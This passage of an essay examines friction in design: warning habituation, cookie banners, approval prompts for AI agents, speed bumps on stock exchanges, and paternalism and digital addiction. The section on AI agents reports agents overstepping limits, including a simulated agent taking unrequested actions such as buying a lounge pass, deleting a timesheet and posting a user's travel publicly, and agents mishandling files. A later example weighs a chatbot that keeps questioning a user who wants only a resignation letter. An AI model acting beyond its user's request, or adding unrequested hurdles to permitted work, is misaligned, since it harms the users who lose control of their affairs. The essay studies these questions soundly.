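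Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, studied the effect outside the laboratory. Each weekday for three weeks, students chose and installed three Android apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and the students had passed a quiz on the list.

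At the start, the students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, those who always saw the same screen refused 55%, while those whose screen kept changing its colours, symbols and animations refused 76%.

The students knew the rule, so confusion can't explain the decline. Some may have noticed that nothing bad happened when they broke it, which would be ordinary learning, not habituation. But both groups could have noticed that, and the decline was much smaller in the group with the changing screen. At least part of the decline must therefore come from seeing the same screen repeatedly.

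This suggests that people may stop paying attention even to occasional prompts, since these students saw fewer than five warnings a day and more than a third of the warnings were justified.

### A banner on every site

After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, websites soon began showing banners that asked visitors to accept cookies, the small files that let companies recognise and track them. The law was meant to give people a free and informed choice. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) examined the records of a company that supplies these banners and found that people mostly wanted the banner to go away. When it had a "Reject All" button, people pressed it 20% of the time.

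The layout of the banner strongly affects how people answer. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, reports that consent rises by 20 to 30 percentage points when a site moves the opt-out button off the first page. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a field study of real notices, estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party cookies if sites left tracking off until visitors chose it. Moving a button wouldn't change so many answers if people were expressing a settled view about tracking.

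People describe themselves as more deliberate than this. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a German survey of about 1,000 internet users in which 33% said they adjusted the settings, 24% accepted everything and 21% rejected everything. In the same survey, 76% found the banners annoying.

Many cookie banners are dark patterns, so they aren't a fair test of honest friction. Estimates in *SoK* suggest that between 54% and 95% of banners fall short of the law's standard for consent. But even an honest banner would have become routine if it appeared on every site.

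The European Commission came to a similar view in November 2025, when it proposed changes to the cookie rules and blamed the current ones for "consent fatigue", according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Under the proposal, people would set their preference once, in the browser, and websites would follow it. *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem* (Kollnig, 2026) supports the idea but reports that the member states proposed rejecting it in June 2026.

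Asking people once about cookies works because the choice is much the same on every site. Asking only once is harder with AI agents because their requests change from minute to minute.

### Agents that ask first

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by running programs, sending messages or spending money. Agents commonly stop and ask the user before some of these actions.

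Developers decide which actions need the user's approval by considering whether an action can be undone and how much damage it could do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that blocks a list of dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones, and refers everything else to the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has an automatic mode that follows similar reasoning. It lets the agent read files freely and edit those in the project folder, because the programmer can review the edits in the project's version history.

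A request can be hard to judge even for someone who reads it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action may not contain the information a user needs. Emailing a spreadsheet to a client looks harmless unless you know that the agent pasted everyone's salaries into it earlier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt had shown the user a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had switched approval off. The paper attributes this to the hundreds of prompts they would otherwise have faced in a session.

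Programmers nearly always approve the permission requests they get from Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97% that August. These rates don't prove carelessness, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who studies each one will also approve 97%.

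To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers' own files were not at risk, and people may check commands more carefully on their own computers. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that the prompts worked poorly, since it was announcing that an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most prompts by default. Still, the decline over a session looks like habituation. The figure for the early prompts is at least as troubling, because five out of six testers approved the command before they had time to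 tire. They may have already formed the habit at work, or they may not have understood the command.

Habits also change over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic suggests that they had stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble. This is plausible, but people who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

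For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider access. If these self-reports are accurate, people still choose which requests to examine, even if they don't read them all.

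People outside the software industry can be much more sceptical. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these unrequested actions. Of this group, 32% let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass, 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

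These prompts were in plain language, and "no" was often the right answer, which may be why people chose it. The session also took only about 11 minutes, so people had little time to get into the habit of clicking through.

### A hundred questions or three

The obvious remedy is to ask only about actions that could do serious harm or can't be undone. These seem rare, since in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, by Claude's estimate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two ways to cut the number of prompts. Developers can confine the agent to a closed workspace where it can do little harm, which Anthropic says reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. They can also ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently read them, although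 many may be objecting to a plan's quality rather than to a danger.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day for 250 working days, and 50 of those 25,000 actions are mistakes that the user would refuse if she understood them. One version of the agent asks her about every action. Another asks only about the three riskiest each day, which include 40 of the 50 mistakes.

For the first version, I use the rates from Anthropic's test, so the user catches 17% of mistakes in the first half of the day and 5% in the second, or 11% on average. In the second version, she may do no better than a tester early in a session, or she may take longer over each question and refuse 60% of the mistakes, like Yan's participants.

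| | Asks 100 times a day | Asks three times, user no more careful | Asks three times, user takes care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in a year | 25,000 | 750 | 750 |
| Seconds spent on each | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Hours spent in a year | 35 | 1 | 6 |
| Mistakes she is asked about | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of those she catches | 11% | 17% | 60% |
| Mistakes caught | 5 or 6 | 7 | 24 |

Asking less often saves a lot of time in either case, but it prevents many more mistakes only if the user spends some of that time on the remaining questions. If she doesn't, the second agent is barely safer than the first, and it would be less safe if its three questions covered fewer than about 65% of the mistakes.

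She has more reason to check the second agent's prompts carefully, because she should refuse about one in 19 of them, instead of one in 500. But her care might fade. If it fell in the same proportion as it did for the students who always saw the same screen, she would end up refusing 38% of the mistakes and catching about 15 a year, which is still far more than with the first agent.

Yan's results suggest that fewer prompts don't necessarily make people careful. One group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who were asked to approve every action, mostly because they said yes when the agent asked. Perhaps writing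 the rules made them feel that the agent was already under control. Yan added some people to this group after random assignment ended, so the comparison isn't perfect.

Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect tiredness or a deadline. An agent that learned from past approvals to stop asking about anything the user usually allows would have the same flaw as a feed that learns from careless clicks.

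### Changing the question

Varying the prompt has the strongest experimental support of the proposed remedies because of the three-week trial. Vance and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment in which people ignored a warning less often in risky situations when its buttons changed position. But even the changing screens lost 11 points in three weeks. Gosline, who advocates friction, concedes in UNSW BusinessThink that people acclimatise quickly and that companies have to keep adapting it. A new colour may also make the user look again without helping her understand what the agent is about to do.

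People might pay more attention to a question that has no automatic answer. Instead of "Allow this payment?", the agent could ask the user to pick the right amount or recipient from three options, which she couldn't do reliably without looking. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In an experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, people clicked through a rapid series of identical messages, and only 14% noticed at once when the text changed. A question about the text would have made the change much harder to miss. In the planning experiment described earlier, the question about hidden assumptions in an AI's plan also reduced overreliance. But writing a response to a warning about manipulation had no detectable benefit, so extra effort alone isn't enough. A person could also pick the right amount without considering whether she wanted to spend it.

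### Undo instead of "Are you sure?"

A confirmation makes people judge an action before they have seen its result. Undo lets the agent act first and gives the user time to reverse what it did. She doesn't have to respond if the result is fine, so she can't get into the habit of clicking "yes" automatically.

Programmers already rely on catching and undoing an agent's mistakes afterwards. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues, whose agent had once asked to delete the computer's C drive, keeps backups and a version history so that mistakes can be undone. Of those surveyed, 52.3% check an agent's work after it finishes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be reversed and how, with stronger warnings for actions that can't be.

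In the invented example, undo would be most useful for the ten mistakes that the second agent never asks about. If the user noticed half of them in time, she could reverse five more, about as many as the first agent's 25,000 prompts caught. But she might not notice them, because people skip reviews as well as prompts. One programmer said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything."

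The evidence for undo comes from what programmers say and do, not from a trial that compared it with confirmation. Undo also works better for some actions than others. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup. To let a user undo an email, it has to hold the message for a minute or an hour before sending, which brings back a delay but requires nothing from the user unless she changes her mind. Sharing a private message can't be undone once a stranger has read it, so the agent still has to ask before sharing one.

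## What does friction cost, and can one company afford it alone?

Having an agent ask before it shares a private message is easy to justify. Many other frictions are harder to defend because they inconvenience everyone who encounters them and benefit only a few people. A company that adds them may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

### What people lose

Most obviously, friction takes users' time. A ten-second pause once a day adds up to about an hour a year for each user, which few people would notice. Across an app with 100 million daily users, it adds up to about 280,000 hours every day.

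Friction also makes people give up on things they meant to do. Nextdoor's questions led more users to abandon their reports, and the compulsory quiz on a privacy policy turned away many parents who wanted to consent. Interruptions can also cause mistakes. A nurse who has to dismiss a pop-up halfway through a list of doses may lose her place and enter one dose twice.

The same friction burdens some people far more than others. One of Chen and Gero's awkward chatbots showed its reply only while the user held down four keys, which is a nuisance for most people and may be impossible for someone who types with one hand. A reply that disappears after 15 seconds is difficult for slow readers. A short wait matters more to a parent filling in a form during a ten-minute work break than to someone with the evening free.

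Sludge in government benefits shows how much damage friction can do. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) divides the burden into learning costs (finding out that a benefit exists and what it requires), compliance costs (filling in forms and gathering documents), and psychological costs (coping with how the process makes people feel).

An eligible person who gives up on a benefit application hasn't decided to go without the benefit. But anyone who looked only at her behaviour might conclude that she didn't much want the money. Sludge distorts revealed preference in the opposite direction from effortless clicking.

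During the Covid-19 pandemic, many Americans couldn't get unemployment benefits quickly. *Administrative burdens in the time of Covid-19* (Herd and Moynihan, 2020) recommends shifting the work from the applicant to the government, with Social Security as a model. Companies can sometimes take on work for their customers in the same way. For example, a bank could check a suspicious account itself before it questions the customer.

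Burdens in American programmes have fallen on average over the past 30 years, but *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality?* (Herd and Moynihan, 2023) finds that they have become more unequally distributed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, points out that programmes for low-income people tend to have the heaviest burdens, so groups such as disabled people, the elderly and people of colour are hit hardest.

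The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed "sludge audits", in which an institution measures the friction it imposes and removes what it can't justify. To do this, the institution needs a way to decide which friction is justified.

### When is a pause worth it?

A simple test compares the average gain with the average cost for each action that the friction interrupts. The friction is worth adding when:

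s × p × B > D + (1 − s) × d × L

- **s** is the share of actions that people would change on reflection.
- **p** is the chance that the friction prompts the change.
- **B** is the benefit of each change.
- **D** is the cost of the delay, which everyone pays.
- **d** is the chance that the friction deters a good action.
- **L** is the loss when it does.

Suppose a bank considers pausing transfers for 30 seconds to ask whether the customer really knows the recipient. It could do this for all transfers or only for those to new recipients. Suppose also that a search engine considers a five-second pause to ask users whether they have worded their search well. All the figures here are invented, including the value of $20 an hour for everyone's time.

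| | Transfer to a new recipient | Any transfer | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share people would change on reflection (s) | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that the pause prompts the change (p) | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Benefit of each change (B) | $2,000 | $2,000 | 5 cents |
| **Average gain** | **80 cents** | **4 cents** | **0.025 cents** |
| Cost of the delay (D) | 17 cents | 17 cents | 2.8 cents |
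| Good actions deterred | 1%, losing $10 each | 1%, losing $10 each | 2%, losing 10 cents each |
| **Average cost** | **27 cents** | **27 cents** | **3 cents** |

The benefit of pausing transfers to new recipients easily exceeds the burden. For the search prompt, the burden is over 100 times the benefit. People would change far more of their searches than their transfers, but a bad search does very little harm. The delay alone would outweigh the benefit unless it lasted less than about a twentieth of a second.

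The middle column shows why targeting matters. In that column, new recipients account for one transfer in 20 and all the scams. Out of a million transfers, the targeted pause interrupts 50,000 and leaves customers about $27,000 better off overall. Pausing every transfer interrupts 20 times as many and leaves customers about $227,000 worse off, assuming it stops the same scams. It would probably stop fewer because of habituation.

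A favourable average can hide a net loss for some customers. Suppose 2% of them use software that reads the screen aloud and need five minutes to get through the pause. The average cost rises by only three cents, so the test result is still favourable. But each of these customers loses time worth about $1.77 for a gain worth 80 cents. Valuing everyone's time equally at least avoids the worse error of pricing each person's hour at their wage, which would make it cheapest to delay the poor.

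The hardest number to estimate is s. A bank can estimate it from customers who later report a scam, but people don't report an evening spent scrolling. The test also leaves out harm to other people, which was the reason for limiting forwarded rumours, and any value deliberation has in itself. A designer can add both to the benefit, though the second would be little more than a guess.

### The cost of going first

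Friction can pass this test and still be bad for the company that adds it. Suppose two video apps each earn $100 million a year. If both add a break every half hour, people watch a little less and each app loses $5 million. If only one adds it, that app loses $20 million because some of its users also switch to the other. A rule that bound both companies would prevent the $15 million loss from switching, but each would still lose $5 million. So neither company would add the break alone or have a reason to ask for the rule.

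Users might reward a slower product if they found it better, as users of the app one sec do. But Buçinca and colleagues found that people resisted bad advice best with the systems they liked least, so a company can't count on users to appreciate friction that works.

Stock exchanges have dealt with a similar problem for years. Their customers compete on speed, and economists have measured much of what that competition costs.

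### How trading became a race

A market maker is a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell a share. In an example from an American appeals court ruling, *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026), the firm offers to buy at $49.95 and to sell at $50.00. It makes its money from the five-cent gap, called the spread.

The same share trades on several exchanges, and news of a price change takes between 185 and 341 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel between their data centres in New Jersey. If the price jumps on one exchange, a market maker's offer on another stays open at the old price until its cancellation arrives. A faster trader can buy at the old price and immediately sell at the new one. This is called latency arbitrage, or "sniping".

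The economist Eric Budish blames the design of the exchanges rather than the traders. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) explains that exchanges process messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose ten firms with identical equipment see the same public news at the same moment. One of them, the market maker, has an outdated offer and tries to cancel it, while the other nine try to trade against it. Each message is equally likely to arrive first, so the market maker loses nine times out of ten. With N firms, it loses with probability (N − 1)/N, however fast they all are.

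Market makers recover these losses by widening the spread. In Budish's model, firms keep joining the race until their spending on speed uses up the profits, which leaves three sums equal:

what investors pay through the spread = profits from sniping = spending on speed

Competing on speed can be very expensive. In 2010 Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and competitors soon made it obsolete. One market maker told the American regulator that it spent at least $10 million a year "to merely reduce, but not eliminate" sniping, according to Rosenbaum. Another, Volant Trading, said the arms race drove it out of the business.

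Budish and two colleagues measured the race using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade, which ordinary trading records omit, so the researchers could see who lost as well as who won. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about one race a minute, and the races most often lasted five to ten microseconds. These races accounted for 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

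An average race was worth about £2, but the researchers estimated that latency arbitrage was worth about $5 billion a year in share trading worldwide, and that ending it would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. A few firms gain enough to defend the system, and they face little opposition because each investor loses too little to complain.

### Thirty-eight miles of cable

Ohm and Frankle used the stock exchange IEX, the Investors Exchange, as an example of desirable inefficiency. Every incoming order passes through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable in a shoebox-sized box, which delays it by 350 microseconds.

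The coil alone would achieve little, because a market maker's cancellation has to go through it too. But IEX gets prices from other exchanges without the delay, so when its software predicts a price is about to move, it can reprice the offers it protects before a sniper's order comes out of the coil. Peng, Guo and Meng report in *IEX's Speed Bump and Its Effect on Adverse Selection* that this takes IEX about 300 microseconds, which leaves a margin of about 50 microseconds.

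Suppose a price rises on another exchange and a sniper's order reaches IEX 200 microseconds later.

| Microseconds after the price rises | Without the coil | With the coil |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The sniper buys at the old price | The sniper's order enters the coil |
| 300 | IEX reprices, too late | IEX reprices the offer |
| 550 | – | The order comes out and finds the new price |

IEX became a full stock exchange in 2016 and added shares in alphabetical order. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) compares shares that had already been added with those still waiting. Trading costs fell on average, with the largest drop for the shares that IEX had traded most before. The effect on how well prices reflected information was mixed. Peng and colleagues compared IEX with nine other exchanges in early 2017. For small and medium-sized companies, IEX was among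 the exchanges where prices were least likely to move against a market maker just after a trade. For large companies, the result depended on how many seconds after the trade they measured.

### Delaying everyone or only some

IEX's delay is symmetric because it applies to every trader. An asymmetric delay holds up only some kinds of order. For example, an exchange might delay all orders except cancellations, so that a market maker can withdraw an outdated offer while the snipers are still waiting.

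Baldauf and Mollner (2019), in *Asymmetric speed bumps*, argue that delaying some orders but not others removes the harmful part of fast trading and keeps the useful part. Fast market makers can offer narrower spreads because they can avoid trades at outdated prices. Snipers, who trade against those outdated prices, profit from information that somebody else paid to discover, which weakens the incentive to do the research. Critics call the unequal delay unfair. Baldauf and Mollner respond that it depends on the type of order, not on who sends it, and that competition should make market makers pass their gains on to investors.

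*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) tested whether delays reduce spending on speed. In the laboratory experiment, 56 students in Toronto raced in groups of three to claim a profit before a computerised market maker cancelled it. Before each round, they could spend some of their money on speed. When there was no delay, they spent 75% of it. A symmetric delay made almost no difference, since it left everyone's chances the same. An asymmetric delay cut the spending by 20%, but the students kept racing because they were also trying to beat each other.

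IEX's coil can therefore protect market makers from snipers without doing much to stop firms from investing in speed. The students' symmetric delay also lacked IEX's repricing software, so the experiment did not fully test IEX's design.

A real asymmetric delay has produced worse results. In 2015 TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, began adding a random delay of one to three milliseconds to orders that would trade immediately. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that fast market makers on Alpha earned more, at the expense of other market makers and overall market quality. The delay protected the fast market makers from ordinary investors as well as from snipers. When an investor split a large purchase across several exchanges, they could see the first trades elsewhere and withdraw their offers on Alpha before her order arrived.

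The laboratory paper reports that another study of the same change found no effect on trading costs across the market, and that Alpha changed its fees at the same time. The evidence on Alpha is therefore mixed, but it gives good reason to ask who gains when a company exempts some people from a delay.

### Trading in batches

Budish would remove the race with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then processes them together at a single price.

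This has two effects. First, a small speed advantage seldom matters. If the exchange held an auction every 100 milliseconds and one firm was 0.1 milliseconds faster than another, the difference would matter only for news that arrived in one 0.1-millisecond window of each interval, or 0.1% of the time. Second, firms that spot an outdated offer have to compete on price. Suppose a market maker is still selling a share at $50.00 after its value has risen to $50.10. On an ordinary exchange, the first sniper to arrive gains ten cents. In an auction, snipers bid against each other and push the price up towards $50.10, so most of the gain goes to the market maker.

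In a model by Budish and two colleagues, the first exchange to make this change would win customers, because investors would prefer it. But rivals could copy it, and competition would then wipe out the profits. All the exchanges would also lose the income they earn from selling fast connections, which comes to more than $1 billion a year for American stock exchanges. They may therefore all do better by not switching.

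This obstacle is different from the one facing the video apps, and easier to overcome. Budish thinks a regulator might only need to make switching worthwhile for one exchange, rather than make every exchange switch.

IEX's history suggests that a slower exchange can survive with some help from shared rules. Under a 2005 rule, exchanges generally can't ignore a better price displayed elsewhere. Rivals objected that IEX's delay meant its prices weren't immediately available. In 2016 the SEC, the American securities regulator, accepted short deliberate delays, and its staff set the threshold at one millisecond. The other 12 exchanges then had to treat IEX's prices like anyone else's (GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Beyond the Speed Bump*, 2016). The New York Stock Exchange had fought IEX's application, but it soon proposed the same delay for one of its own exchanges (WatersTechnology's *NYSE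 Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American*).

By the third quarter of 2026, IEX handled over 4% of American share trading and about 8.5% of share trading on exchanges. It opened an options exchange that October, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house for those trades. The appeals court had rejected a challenge to the options exchange by Citadel Securities, a large high-speed trading firm. But in June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the 2005 rule, according to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026). If the rule were abolished, IEX would have to attract orders that it now receives because of the rule.

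### Where the comparison breaks down

IEX's coil slows machines, but the delay is too short for a human investor to notice, let alone use to reconsider a purchase. A blink lasts hundreds of times as long. Evidence from stock exchanges therefore can't show whether a pause helps people deliberate. The closest parallel in a feed would be software that updated its predictions less often.

A shared slowdown would also harm search users more than snipers. Snipers value speed only because it puts one firm ahead of another, so they would lose very little if all of them slowed down equally. A quick answer to a search is useful however long other people wait for theirs, so a rule that slowed every search engine would waste users' time even though it would stop them from switching.

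The lesson about competition carries over better. Companies may keep a design that serves their customers badly, even when they know of a better one, because none would profit from changing it. A rule can solve that problem, but first somebody has to show that the slower design is better.

### When AI removes the effort

Some frictions protect people even though no one designed them to. In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz ranks activities by difficulty, from 0 (automatic or by default) to 1 (easy), 2 (possible but annoying), and higher numbers for harder activities. He argues that small changes in effort greatly affect how much people do something, often more than whether it is legal.

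He thinks friction is bad by default, and he would love AI to deal with his paperwork. But some friction is "load bearing", meaning that an institution depends on it. Homework worked partly because it took effort. Courts can cope with the number of lawsuits because filing one is expensive and unpleasant. If AI moves such tasks from category 2 to category 1, the institutions may break even if nobody changes their rules.

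Job applications are Mowshowitz's clearest case. Applying used to be so tedious that most people applied for fewer jobs than they should have, and employers could read what they received. If an employer spends five minutes on each application, reading 50 takes about four hours, but if AI helps 1,000 people apply, reading them all takes about 83 hours. Mowshowitz says that in the software industry, applying through a public website no longer works.

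His essay relies on examples, with little data, and doesn't show that the old friction selected the right people. Tedious forms favour applicants with time and patience, not necessarily those who are best at the job. AI that fills in forms could also help eligible people claim the benefits that Herd and Moynihan worry about, but it also makes it easier to send a thousand false claims.

If one chatbot company refused to write job applications, applicants would use another chatbot, and no friction would be restored. An employer is better placed to add friction, because every applicant has to go through its hiring process. Mowshowitz prefers frictions that don't destroy anything, such as a fee, because somebody receives the money, whereas nobody gets lost time back. But one reader of his essay objected that a fee is always harder on people with less money. At $1 per application, someone out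 of work who applied for 200 jobs would pay $200, while a well-paid engineer who applied for three would barely notice.

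## What if people do not want to be slowed down?

A bank that pauses a transfer may be able to show that the pause saves its customers more than it costs them. Some customers will still object because nobody asked whether they wanted it. Their complaint is about who gets to decide, so a better cost estimate won't resolve it.

Suppose a user named Nora asks a chatbot to write her letter of resignation. The chatbot's designers want people to reflect, so it first asks what she hopes to gain by leaving and whether she has talked to her manager. She types, "Stop asking me questions and just write it." The chatbot would receive the same message whether she had planned this for six months and had a contract elsewhere, or had walked out of a meeting in a rage ten minutes earlier.

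### The case against asking again

If the chatbot carries on, its designers are overruling Nora about her own job in the name of her autonomy. Philosophers call this paternalism, which means interfering with a person for her own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill allowed very little of it. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is sure to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, you may grab him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, you may warn him but must then let him decide, and resigning from a job is a risk of this second kind.

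Wanting speed can also be a considered preference. Nora may have already done her thinking on long walks and need the chatbot only for the typing.

The designers who write questions to slow users down know almost nothing about the individual user, and they have biases and interests of their own. They can be as overconfident as any user. Their employers may profit from longer conversations and can describe almost any obstacle as a chance to reflect.

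People can also argue for friction in a way that no evidence could disprove. If they treat Nora's answers as a sign that the questions are working, and her objections as impatience that shows how badly she needs them, they leave her no way to refuse.

Even people who worry about chatbots taking over users' judgement accept part of this objection. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its own value judgements risks disempowering them, even when this is well-intentioned. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who is entitled to define a flourishing life (individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions) but doesn't answer.

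On the other side, *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that surface agreement is not evidence of autonomy. A person under coercion may state her decision firmly, and someone who has gradually handed her judgement to a machine may be entirely satisfied. The paper would look at how a person reached the decision: whether they had real alternatives, whether the reasons were their own, and whether they could have disagreed. These are sensible things to want to know about Nora, but the chatbot can't work them out from one line of text and would have to ask her more questions.

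### Paying to be stopped

If people's behaviour always showed what they wanted, hardly anyone would pay for a tool that got in their way. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these.

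The economists let some participants, chosen at random, set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, the app closed. Most people could reopen it, some only after a wait of two, five or 20 minutes. Separately, they paid randomly chosen participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

| | Self-set limits | Payment for cutting down |
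|---|---|---|
| Fall in daily use while in effect | 22 minutes (16%) | 56 minutes (39%) |
| Fall in the three weeks after payment ended | – | 19 minutes |
| Fall in the three weeks after that | – | 12 minutes |

The limits were optional, but 89% of the people who could set one chose one strict enough to restrict their use, and 78% still had one in the last weeks of the study. Only about 4% opted out permanently. When the researchers offered money to switch the limits off for three weeks, people were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep them.

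The payments show that use is partly habit, since people went on using the apps less after the money stopped. Habit also makes weak self-control more costly. In the researchers' model, an extra minute a day over three weeks leads to about 0.34 of a minute a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three after that, and so on. If the extra minute continues indefinitely, these after-effects add up to about 0.49 of a minute. That additional use strengthens the habit in its turn, which gives:

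long-run effect of one extra minute = 1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + … ≈ 2 minutes

Habit therefore roughly doubles the effect measured with the limits. Using the slightly larger effect that the limits had at first, the model estimates that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

That figure depends on the model's assumptions and on volunteers recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads early in the pandemic. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, which probably raised the effect. They define a self-control problem as using more than one would have chosen in advance, which treats the plan, rather than the wish of the moment, as the true preference. Kleinberg and colleagues made the same choice when they sided with "system 2", though in this study many people backed their plans with money.

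Many others did not want the limits. About 42% of participants would give up nothing to keep them, and 42% said at the start that they used their phones the right amount. By the model's estimate, self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day to phone use for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A compulsory limit would treat all these people alike, whereas the voluntary one improved an index of addiction and well-being two to three times as much for the people who had most wanted to cut down.

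The limits people set for themselves would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but use fell by only 22 minutes, mostly because people overrode the limits and gave themselves more time. Some of those extensions were lapses, but in other cases people probably had good reasons to stay on YouTube.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper based on the same experiment, puts the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. It also cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to Americans. People can use something more than they would like and still be much better off with it, so it makes more sense to help them use less than to take it away.

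### Products that users wish did not exist

People sometimes do things they would rather not do for reasons other than poor self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They asked first about quitting while everyone else stayed, and then about quitting when the other participating students at the same university had also been offered money to quit. Finally, they asked how much each student would pay, or want to receive, for all the participants to quit together. The choices involved real money, and the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if two-thirds of a university's students signed up.

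| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted for quitting alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted when others were also asked to quit | $40 | $36 |
| What users would pay for all participants to quit | $28 | $10 |
| What non-users would pay for the same thing | $67 | $39 |
| Users who would be better off without the product | 64% | 48% |

The dollar figures are averages. The first row is the usual measure of a product's value, and by that measure both apps do a lot of good. The measure in the third row leads to the opposite conclusion. Students said they stayed on the apps mostly because they feared missing out. When the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, those apps kept a large positive value, so the students weren't simply expressing a dislike of technology companies. Bursztyn and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version that the American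 Economic Review published in December 2025.

A student in this trap may have excellent self-control. Because her friends are on TikTok, opening it is her best option, and a limit on her phone alone would leave her out. A rule that slowed everyone down might give her what she wants, so it is hard to call the rule paternalistic towards her. But it would also bind the 36% of TikTok users and 52% of Instagram users whom the apps didn't make worse off. And the students were pricing a complete shutdown, so their answers don't show how many would want a ten-second delay.

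AI tools for schoolwork may be a similar trap. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium chatbot subscription, worth $60, for their child. Parents offered over 60% more when 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than when 20% did. Some parents also read about the Turkish trial's finding that unrestricted use of a chatbot had lowered pupils' later test scores. They became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on learning but offered about as much for the subscription as before. However, 57% of them preferred a world in which no students could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

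A company that looked only at sales would conclude that the warning had made no difference. The parents' behaviour was a poor guide to the arrangement they wanted, because none of them could buy it on their own.

### What people want from AI tools

Few studies have asked directly whether people want friction in AI tools, and the closest evidence is mixed. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 about 45 tasks an AI agent might do for them. People wanted the agent to do the whole task in 15% of answers, none of it in 16%, and something in between in the rest. Preferences varied a lot by subject. For communication, 25% of answers favoured handing over the whole task, while for mental health and emotional support, 32% favoured no automation.

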